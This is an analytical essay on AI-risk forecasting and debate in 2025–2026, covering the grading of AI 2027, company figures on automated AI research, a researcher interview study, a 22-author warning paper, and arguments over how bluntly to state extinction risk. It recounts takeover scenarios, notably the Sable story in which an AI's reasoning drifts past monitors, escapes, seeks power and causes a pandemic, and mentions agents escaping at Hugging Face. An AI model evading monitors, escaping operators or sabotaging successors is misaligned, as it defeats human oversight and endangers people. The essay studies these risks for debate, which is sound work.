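In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the quantities it could measure had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July 2026 it put the figure closer to 75 per cent. In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after the story's publication. If the rest of the story ran late by the same proportion, the coder would arrive in spring 2028 at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, or in autumn 2027 at 75 per cent.

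Some things happened sooner than in AI 2027. The American defence department signed contracts worth up to $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, whereas in the story such contracts begin to expand in late 2026. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters said AI companies' revenue was higher than predicted.

AI 2027 was least accurate on how much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity that matters most to its scenario. The forecasters conceded that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high. AI 2027 came out before METR released a trial in which AI tools appeared to slow experienced programmers down. The forecasters thought the speed-up in late 2025 was about what they had expected for the start of that year. The evidence on the speed-up is poor. One reader pointed out that staff estimates of it in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6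 ranged from 30 to 700 per cent.

The AI Futures Project's revised model, *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), predicts slower progress than the grade alone would suggest. It puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's old model did, largely because the group now expects less help from AI before that point. The two results are compatible because the grade measures how fast AI progressed in 2025, while the model estimates how much progress will accelerate later. A company could stay near the story's early pace without ever reaching its sudden acceleration.

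One LessWrong reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can grade a prediction that a model has the right goals until something goes badly wrong. The early forecasts in *AI 2027* are mostly about computing power, test scores and money, so even if they all came true, that would be weak evidence that a model like Agent-4 would turn against its makers.

There is little sign that the scenario's partial success changed its critics' minds, perhaps because their objections did not depend on its short-term forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that their argument held even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast, because the benefits and dangers come from use. Better test scores in 2025 are therefore not evidence against it. Bender objected to the genre, and she would not have withdrawn that objection even if some of the numbers were close. It was Kokotajlo's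 group that visibly changed its forecasts, partly in response to criticism.

There is no good measurement of the views of researchers as a whole before and after *AI 2027*. AI Impacts' latest survey took place four months before the scenario appeared, so the scenario can't explain the survey's higher estimate of extinction risk. Field and colleagues spoke to researchers after it appeared but hadn't asked the same people beforehand.

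### A year in the title

The year in the title got attention, but it also caused the most persistent misunderstanding. In November 2025 the group added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI when it published, while its medians were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance and every other year less may still think there is an even chance that the event comes after 2030. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said the story's dates had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

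Lifland also said they had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He accepted that a vaguer story is more likely to be true (the conjunction problem), but thought a specific one was worth having even if it was unlikely. Kokotajlo's group offered to bet against anyone who disagreed with its forecasts and to pay $2,500 for a good rival scenario. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with Kokotajlo's group and another forecasting project, analysed a survey that set out to track something close to the "AI 2027 worldview". Researchers who doubted the plot could still compare actual progress with the scenario.

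The dates in AI 2027 probably helped with technical readers. Farhadi and Lambert could argue about evidence and speed, and titotal could argue about a formula, whereas the story of an overnight takeoff had mostly attracted remarks about Mars and science fiction. This was a better quality of disagreement, partly because the AI systems of 2025 had made automated research much easier to imagine.

With everyone else, the dates will hurt the forecast's credibility more each year. If no superintelligence exists at the end of 2027, many people will say the forecast failed, and few of them will have read the note about medians. Kokotajlo and his co-authors anticipated something like this in the race ending, where by 2028 people joke about the AI safety community because the disasters it predicted never came. In the story, those people turn out to be wrong. A sceptic will reasonably answer that failed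 predictions are not evidence for a warning.

The group's next publication, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), may be misread in the same way. Readers who compare only the two titles could conclude that Kokotajlo has pushed his prediction thirteen years later. The publication describes the United States and China agreeing to hold back superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, explained that it shows what his team thinks *should* happen.

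## Automated AI research: the self-improvement argument restated

In *AI 2027*, the trouble begins when a company hands its research over to AI systems. By 2026, real companies were trying to do the same and publishing figures on their progress. People worried about self-improving AI could now cite these figures, and some of the best-known scientists in machine learning joined them in making the case.

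### Handing over the work in stages

In the older picture of self-improvement, a program becomes smarter by rewriting its own code. Today's models get their abilities mainly from training, so developers improve them by training them further or building new ones. Developers write training software, gather data, run small experiments, work out why some failed and decide what to try next. In automated AI research, AI systems do these jobs, so a model can help build its successor without changing itself.

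Chan and colleagues concentrate on software improvements because a company can use a better model to develop the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. They also expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other kinds of work, because that research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and the companies know their own procedures better than anyone else's.

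Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025, 17 described AI taking over research gradually, in roughly the same sequence. AI first speeds up researchers who still make all the decisions, then does parts of a project alone while people set the direction, and finally runs whole projects. One professor expected people to be the bottleneck by that last stage, and thought companies would try to remove them "by all means".

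In 22 of the interviews, researchers discussed what evidence they would look for to tell whether this is happening. A scientist at one of the leading companies tracked the length of the tasks that AI can complete. He thought 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away, which would mean about spring 2027 if each doubling took four months, as he assumed. A doctoral student wanted to see an AI invent a new way of improving models after their main training and show that it works on a fairly large model. A researcher at a big technology company would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at judging research ideas in fields they had not been trained on.

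### What the companies report

Anthropic has published figures showing that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Google reported using AI in almost all work that involves code and, to varying degrees, to generate research ideas.

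The companies made these measurements themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to rate the work. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

Even accurate figures of this kind would be a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. If AI instantly did the work that used to take 26 per cent of a research team's hours, the other 74 per cent would take as long as before, so the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent, it would finish ten times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because cheap AI labour makes it worth trying things that nobody had time for, or smaller, because people have to check the results.

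The economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors examined when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human staff or computing power in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Chan and colleagues cite their analysis for the view that the gains from automation have not reached that point, though newer systems are probably getting close. So the companies' figures are good evidence that the handover has started, but not that an intelligence explosion is under way.

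### Twenty-five interviews

Field and colleagues give the fullest account of what researchers who work on or near this subject think about it. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at the leading AI companies, four had left them, nine were at universities, and five came from other businesses and nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth, citing technical limits such as computing power, so at least 11 expressed both the worry and the doubt.

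Those two views are compatible, because most of the worries did not require an explosion. In 18 interviews, people said automated research would make every other AI risk worse, and in 17 they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. A steady speed-up could cause both problems. One scientist at a leading company complained that others had "an all or nothing view", as if self-improvement would suddenly start working one day. He thought it was already happening gradually.

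Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. The abstract gives a higher count, 17 of 25, for a more loosely worded expectation that such systems would increasingly be reserved for companies or governments. The most common reason for expecting companies to withhold the models was that selling them would help competitors. Another was that computing power is scarce, and a former company scientist guessed that $100,000 of it might do research worth $1 million in salaries. A start-up founder disagreed because companies must keep raising money and investors want to see revenue.

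Field and colleagues found seven of their 25 interviewees by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and eight through workshops, including one on models that improve themselves. The other ten came through recommendations and professional connections, many of them made at a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team also asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them. But someone who had never thought about the subject was unlikely to be invited and even less likely to accept, so "20 of 25" is not an estimate for the whole field.

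Field also worked out the categories alone, and an AI model sorted the answers for the charts, so the quotations are more informative than small differences between the counts.

### Companies and universities

The clearest division was between researchers at companies and those at universities. Everyone at a leading company had thought about automated AI research and discussed it regularly at work, and said their employers encouraged this. One was impressed that the company's leaders brought up the dangers themselves. The academics had often given the subject little thought, and one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers ever considered it.

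Some of this was due to concern about reputation. Another doctoral student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people discussed it freely in Silicon Valley. A company scientist thought academics also feared losing funding. One professor said academics treat scepticism as a sign of competence, so someone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. Some of the mockery once aimed at the overnight story has therefore persisted, and now affects a much more modest claim.

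The interviews suggest several other reasons for the division, though none of them shows which side is right. A former company scientist said that people inside the companies had watched confident objections fail one after another as models improved. This is an advantage, since outsiders see the newest models late. But people who already expect rapid progress are also more likely to take jobs at these companies, and some sceptics pointed out that investors reward companies for bold promises, while reviewers punish academics for making them.

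The division isn't complete. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, while the scientist who complained about "all or nothing" thinking worked at a leading company. Views may also differ by country. A professor in China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away and that Chinese companies cared more about making money from applications. A few Europeans described similar scepticism, but this is too little evidence to compare countries.

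Machine learning conferences have started to include the subject, as with the 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement. A workshop needs only a few organisers and willing reviewers, so it doesn't show that most researchers believe in an intelligence explosion. It does give doctoral students somewhere to present work on self-improvement without first having to defend the topic.

### A warning with 22 signatures

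Chan and colleagues' paper, published on 28 September 2026, was partly a review of evidence and partly a public statement. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who laid much of the foundation for deep learning, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. The other authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; the philosopher Hilary Greaves; the economist Anton Korinek; and Tom Davidson, whose forecasts of takeoff had circulated for years among people worried about AI.

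In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) reported that they wrote in a personal capacity. She also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Dawn Song, listed in the paper only as a Berkeley researcher, is a vice-president of AI research at Meta.

The authors call the evidence for an intelligence explosion "preliminary", and mixed or indirect in places, and they spend much of the paper on what could prevent one. They are less cautious about automation. According to the abstract, AI will probably be doing most of the work of AI research in a few years, and could be doing all of it. The main text only asks readers to take full automation in that time seriously. A sceptical researcher could fairly start by questioning the automation forecast, because the date of mid-2028 for automating projects that take months comes from extrapolating recent trends, which the authors themselves call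 tentative.

One calculation shows how much the old argument had changed. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. By this estimate, the computers could match the daily output of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the figure is off by a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands employed by the leading companies.

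Karnofsky had made a similar calculation in 2022 to show how AI systems could defeat humanity by sheer numbers. Chan and colleagues used theirs to estimate the size of a research department. Their estimate assumes that AI as good as the best researchers would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI could switch the computers that now serve its customers to research.

The paper leaves out most of the overnight story's plot, including the lone program, the leap in a single night and the molecular weapon. Forethought, the think tank where Davidson works, had however listed nanotechnology beside bioweapons and drone swarms in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, so even people who agree about the feedback loop differ over which dangers to mention. Chan and colleagues keep the idea of a decisive lead, though a state or a company holds it, and they keep human extinction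 as the extreme case of losing control.

They hardly argue for the claim about goals. They write that "misaligned" systems could sabotage their successors or escape their operators, and give the break-in at Hugging Face as an example, but do not explain why a much more capable system would want to. Surveyed researchers had rated power-seeking the least likely of eleven traits for future AI systems. The paper may have been easier to sign because it does not argue at length for the point that many researchers doubt most. Its evidence about automation is not enough to judge how likely a takeover is.

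The recommendations also match what many interviewees wanted. They were split over "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One objection was that a limit precise enough to enforce, such as a test score, would no longer measure the danger itself. Almost all favoured more transparency. Chan and colleagues likewise put reporting first. They suggest that governments should require companies to disclose how much research AI does, consider having outsiders evaluate systems before companies use them internally, and develop ways to pause particular research work in data centres.

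### How people answered

Journalists led with the names, crediting the warning in headlines to "AI pioneers", to "Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists" and, in HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, to the "godfathers" of AI. On the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* paired Hinton's name with the paper's most dramatic number, that a year of progress might one day take only five weeks.

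Coverage did not always keep the paper's hedges. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, first wrote that, according to the researchers, AI able to automate its own improvement *will* create an intelligence explosion. Further down, he explained that they thought this far from certain and listed the main obstacles. Anyone who read only the first few lines would have come away with a much stronger claim than the researchers made. The figure of five weeks also depends on all the assumptions behind the paper's estimate of a tenfold speed-up.

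Hinton was more measured. According to 董, he wrote in a post on 3 October that the idea was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon.

The technologist Ramez Naam was unconvinced. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he thought AI's results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat. Epoch AI's index gives him some support, since the best models have improved at about the same rate since 2024 even as AI took over most of the coding. AI may still have contributed if research was getting harder at the same time. But anyone who believes automation is already accelerating AI has to explain why the index doesn't show it.

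HotNews.ro noted that LeCun, the third of the "godfathers", was not involved in the paper. We can't infer much from his absence alone, since he may not have been asked, but his objection to language models would apply to the paper too.

Cybernews ran its October poll just after the paper came out. A quarter of respondents thought AI could already improve itself. Playtech reported that another 21.4 per cent expected this within two years and 35 per cent within three to 25 years, while only 2.9 per cent said it would never happen. The poll's broad definition may be why so many thought it had already happened. A system only had to help create a better version that could continue the process with little human involvement.

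The same people worried more about misuse than about runaway machines. Asked about the biggest danger of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent chose misuse by people, 28.2 per cent chose effects on society such as concentrated power, and 20.4 per cent chose AI with the wrong goals. Slightly more than half thought AI would need a fundamental breakthrough to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The share rose to 69.6 per cent for AI far better than the best experts, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, the French report on the poll. So a researcher can believe that AI is already improving itself and still doubt that this will soon lead to superintelligence.

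About 55 per cent wanted to slow or pause work on the most advanced systems. But the poll can't show whether the paper had any effect, because a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic was also in the news.

### Why the idea became respectable

Better evidence is the most obvious explanation for the change. In 2016 no AI system had improved deep learning, as Walsh pointed out, and by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the companies that build it. Hinton's remark about recent converts fits this explanation, and so does Horvitz's career. He was already a prominent scientist when he chaired the AAAI panel that reported overall scepticism in 2009, so his view can't have changed because someone more respectable began making the argument.

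Paul Christiano is a similar case. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he had long believed takeoff would be relatively gradual. In September he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term", and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

The timing fits less well. The interviews took place in 2025, before Anthropic published its 26 per cent figure, and 20 of the 25 people interviewed already considered automated research an urgent risk. The share of surveyed researchers who gave the explosion argument at least even odds hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although AI improved enormously. Better evidence probably made people take the subject more seriously, and made fully automated research seem closer, without persuading most of them that an explosion would follow.

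The press cared who the messengers were, as the headlines show. The names may also have made it safer for other researchers to speak, since it is harder to call someone a crackpot when Hinton, Bengio and Barto have signed the same argument. But well-known names were probably not enough. Several of them had already signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, and the share of researchers who gave human-level AI at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome was lower that autumn than the year before.

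Sceptics often point to commercial interest. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported that when company leaders announced in early 2025 that AI would soon match people, many researchers took it for marketing. Warnings can also work as marketing, because a product that might transform the world sounds worth investing in. By August 2026, self-improvement had attracted a great deal of money. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) listed a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence that had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and another, Discovery Loop, that planned to use its automated research system first on its own designs. OpenAI had hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of a rival company, to lead its work on self-improvement.

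Commercial interest explains quite well why people talk about self-improvement more freely at companies than at universities, but it explains the paper less well. Most of its authors don't work for AI companies, and several of its proposals would require those companies to spend money and be less secretive. A large company might still welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow, although the authors want the strictest rules to apply to the companies with the most capable systems.

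The motive also doesn't settle whether the warning is true. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, thought the executives who called for a slowdown might be serving themselves, but that ignoring the danger could still be catastrophic. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reported that Hinton, who no longer works for Google, was pleased that Anthropic was warning people about its own technology. Kennedy joked that Anthropic's new investors couldn't say its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hadn't warned them, as the company had just sold shares to the public.

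Commercial interest does the most harm to the evidence. AI companies hold most of the data on how much AI speeds up research, choose which figures to publish, and profit if those figures impress investors. An academic is sensible to discount Anthropic's 26 per cent figure on those grounds, but would have much less reason to do so if independent auditors had measured it.

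## Whether to lead with the scenario one believes

Someone who expects a fast takeoff may face listeners who find the idea ridiculous. She has to decide whether to tell them at once that she thinks AI may kill everyone or to begin with a smaller or more familiar problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander observed that people on both sides of this question refuse to adjust their message for publicity, and that both also think their own message is the better publicity. That coincidence makes their claims about what persuades people somewhat suspect.

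### Starting with something familiar

The best-known argument for caution concerns "weirdness points". In *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely*, Wildeford (2014) set down an idea he had often heard but never seen properly explained, that people will tolerate only so much oddity from one person. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on *Weirdness Points*, someone with dozens of unconventional beliefs and habits seems too eccentric to bother with, while an otherwise respectable person who pushes one strange idea has a chance. In *The economy of weirdness*, a blogger comically advised wearing a suit, following the right sports and using good grammar, then spending the whole weirdness budget on one impassioned speech for invertebrate equality.

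The story of an overnight takeover uses up a lot of this tolerance at once, while a talk about a robot that cheats its reward uses up almost none. Alexander described a related hope among the moderates that a cautious approach will maintain good relations with academics, companies and governments, who prefer to deal with people who seem normal.

The comparison with a budget is misleading in one respect, because how much a claim strains a listener's patience depends on who is listening and when. Field and colleagues found in interviews that an intelligence explosion is an ordinary subject at the leading companies and can be an embarrassing one at universities. Nobody seems to have measured how much one odd claim reduces a listener's patience with the next.

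Moderates also hope that people who start with a mild problem will reach the larger worry themselves. In the comments on Gates and Burns's study, in which researchers gave their highest ratings to a text that hardly mentioned catastrophe, one commenter suggested introducing uncontroversial arguments that fit what researchers already believe but have implications they haven't considered. The commenter thought that months or a year later, these researchers might be more open to arguments about extinction, or might even reinvent them. Another commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read the top-rated text and carry on with her career as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk about risk would at least learn that a field of research on it exists. Neither had any evidence, since the study didn't follow its participants afterwards.

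The suggestion frightened a third reader, who worried about choosing arguments because they convince people and not because they are true, since that method works equally well for false conclusions. The first reader answered that he had never proposed saying anything untrue, and that he would be happy for sceptics to use the same approach on him. He also thought that suggesting a topic left people freer to disagree than pushing a conclusion did.

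This is a good defence of choosing where to begin, but it doesn't fully answer the worry. A speaker can mislead people with true statements by leaving out the ones that count against her. Someone who chose her material by Gates and Burns's ratings would also end up presenting mostly what researchers already accept, and would never find out whether they had a good objection to the rest.

### Saying the whole thing first

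Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, makes the fullest case for bluntness in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page that accompanies the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He first argues from honesty. If an advocate talks about bioterrorism because she is secretly worried about superintelligence, the reasons she considers bioterrorism secondary will also make her arguments about it seem slightly off. Listeners may conclude that she is confused or hiding something, and either would make her a poor ally.

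The internet makes it riskier for a speaker to leave out the scenario she believes. A researcher who enjoys her talk on reward hacking can look her up that evening and find ten years of posts about the end of the world. He may then reinterpret the whole talk as recruitment, including the parts that were sound. If she had mentioned her larger worry in one sentence, the posts would not have surprised him.

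Soares also thinks milder messages lead people to work on the wrong problem. Rules against deepfakes, or even against AI-assisted bioterrorism, would do little to stop a company from building a superintelligence. Work on the visible faults of chatbots could also fail to address the danger, as Cotra feared. And if superintelligence could arrive within a few years, there may be no time to introduce the subject gradually.

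His evidence that bluntness works comes mostly from politicians. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he described a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, including self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity, and that this might start in as little as three years.

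The story shows that people sometimes underestimate their listeners. It is weaker evidence about machine learning researchers, who, unlike elected officials, have professional reasons to doubt claims about self-improvement. Soares acknowledged that some people think the officials are only saying what their supporters want to hear. In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one person thought the anecdote showed which beliefs go over well, not how to express them. Another thought that politicians in Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved.

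The commenters also disputed whether bluntness has political drawbacks. Soares would have preferred SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to focus openly on extinction. A critic answered that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack. Soares himself recalled that when he first gave this advice, he had expected it to make the bill less likely to pass but to improve the public conversation.

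Being honest doesn't always mean giving the most alarming message. One commenter, reasoning from a 25 per cent chance of disaster, said he couldn't honestly announce that AI development was ridiculous and should stop, because he thought some ways of stopping it would make things worse. He compared this to the Iranian leftists who were sure the Shah's regime should end but did not foresee what would replace it. Someone else advised against treating a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend a belief is obvious, but thought many people cite uncertainty about the exact odds to avoid saying that they are quite sure the race to superintelligence is reckless.

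### One conference talk, three ways

Much of this argument fails to distinguish between leaving out a claim, changing when one makes it, and choosing a different true example for it. Suppose a researcher has twenty minutes to speak at a machine learning conference. She thinks AI will take over AI research within a few years, become superintelligent some months later, and probably escape human control.

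She could speak only about reward hacking and leave takeoff out. All speakers leave out most of what they believe, and an audience that came to hear about reward hacking isn't owed her views about the end of the world. The omission becomes misleading when she asks the audience for something. If she tells students that reward hacking is the most important safety problem, while privately thinking that solving it would not prevent the disaster, some of them may choose a doctorate for a reason she doesn't believe. It would also be misleading to answer "deepfakes" if someone asked what worried her most.

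Or she could begin with reward hacking, go on to automated research, and give her forecast in the last five minutes. People who would have stopped listening at the word "superintelligence" would hear the evidence first, and everyone could still object to the conclusion. But she might never get to it. If she saves the forecast for a talk next year, as the commenter on Gates and Burns's study half suggested, she will have left it out for most of the audience, because they will never hear the later talk.

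Finally, she could state her forecast but illustrate it with an AI that hacks into data centres instead of one that builds molecular machines. This is honest if she thinks the hacking could happen, even if she considers the machines more likely, because both examples support the same claim. But it is easy to change the claim by accident. The dinner guest who mentioned Iran, for example, was describing people who misuse an AI that obeys them, which requires different precautions from an AI that escapes human control. If every example her audience accepts involves slow progress, she should also ask whether she has good reasons to expect fast progress.

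A speaker can usually change the order or the example without harm, provided they get to the claim and believe the example. Leaving the claim out is the practice that most needs to be defended as honest, and the one Soares mainly attacked.

### A book with its conclusion in the title

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, makes the strong claim in its title. Inside the book, according to *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, they limit the claim to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. The first part argues for this claim, and the second tells a story about Sable, an AI made by a fictional company called Galvanic.

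Galvanic sets Sable to think about hard math problems for sixteen hours overnight. Sable reasons in long lists of numbers instead of English, and its way of thinking changes so much that alarms trained on its earlier thoughts no longer go off. It escapes, looks for ways to gain power, and eventually causes a pandemic. In a LessWrong discussion of the review *More Was Possible*, a reader pointed out that Sable considers making itself smarter but decides against it for now, because it can't be sure that a smarter version would keep its goals. The intelligence explosion comes only after Sable controls the planet.

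Yudkowsky and Soares made this story milder than they could have. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible" scenario. They thought Galvanic could plausibly have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible and got a superintelligence straight away, but that such a quick story would have felt less believable. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, from the same source, they called their choice "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They also sketched a version without any breakthrough, in which AI gradually spreads through the economy and people patch each fault, until one ordinary day the AI systems become able to take over if they cooperate.

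They treat nanotechnology similarly. They still think a superintelligence would most likely invent something at least as powerful, and say so at length in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. But they kept that analysis out of the book and wrote a takeover that doesn't need molecular machines, because they considered their guess unnecessary to the argument. The two authors who most strongly oppose softening the message therefore chose a milder example than the one they believe, though they made their view public. A reviewer for Arc thought that, to assemble a wider coalition, they also played down their transhumanism, including their hope that people will one day re-engineer themselves and build a safe superintelligence.

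The milder example didn't stop reviewers from bringing up nanotechnology. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier, an editor at the magazine *Asterisk* who worries about superintelligence herself, called the "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond" that appear late in the story a Yudkowsky classic. A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the machines play no part in the takeover. Shariatmadari (2025), in the *Guardian*'s *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, brought up Yudkowsky's old prediction about nanotechnology and 2010, though he added that a serial doom-monger can "still be right".

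Collier mainly objected that Yudkowsky and Soares spend only two sentences of the introduction on fast takeoff and never defend it, although she thought their case depended on it. They say humanity gets one chance to build a safe superintelligence. She argued that if AI improves gradually, people can learn from weaker systems and will have more than one chance.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* responds by comparing the problem to deflecting an asteroid. Engineers can draw on everything they know about spacecraft, but they still get only one attempt if missing it would kill everyone. Similarly, experience with weak AI might help a great deal without giving anyone practice against an AI strong enough to win. In the comments, Collier admitted that she had exaggerated the role of the intelligence explosion but maintained that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with new abilities. Another commenter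 replied that today's models already have similar thoughts and that Sable is just better at acting on them.

Both have a point. The asteroid example shows that a single decisive test doesn't require a sudden jump, but it leaves open how much people could learn beforehand. The title's claim of certain death holds only if they learn too little. Collier said she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who praised the book, wrote in his *Book Review* that he wanted only to add "probably" before "dies". The strong title led even people who shared the worry about AI to spend time on the difference between "probably" and "certainly".

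*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did attract readers. Zvi reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it reached eighth place in Apple's nonfiction chart and second in its British one. Some people who disagreed with the book also took it seriously. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the American military's AI centre, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but conceded in his endorsement that his doubt might be a failure of imagination. Others saw the book as science fiction, as critics had always seen the overnight story. The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) described it as partly "third-rate sci-fi".

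Most of the reviewers were journalists, bloggers or people already involved in AI safety, and machine learning researchers are harder to find among them. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, came closest to being one. In his review, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recommended the book and wrote that, having failed to see as far ahead as its authors, he should at least update his views. A sympathetic reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI systems work and didn't get one. Researchers would probably miss that too, but the book was for the general public, so it is a poor test of how researchers respond to a blunt message.

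AI in Context retold Sable's story in a 40-minute video and moved it closer to the systems researchers know. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the team simplified the plot and changed some abilities that no current model has. The video's page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to three critiques of the book. These links are a practical answer to the worry about choosing arguments for their effect, because viewers persuaded by the story can go straight to its critics.

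These reviews date from 2025, so they can't show whether the events of 2026 changed the book's standing. Both sides can cite the break-in at Hugging Face. As in Sable's story, AI systems assigned a set task got out and did things their makers hadn't foreseen. But OpenAI's agents had no plan to take over the world, and people caught them and studied what they had done, which is the kind of second chance Collier expected. Yudkowsky's colleague had already answered that people can learn only a limited amount about a strong AI from a weak one's failed attempt. Even the public warnings of September 2026, from Christiano and from Chan and colleagues, were weaker than the book's title.
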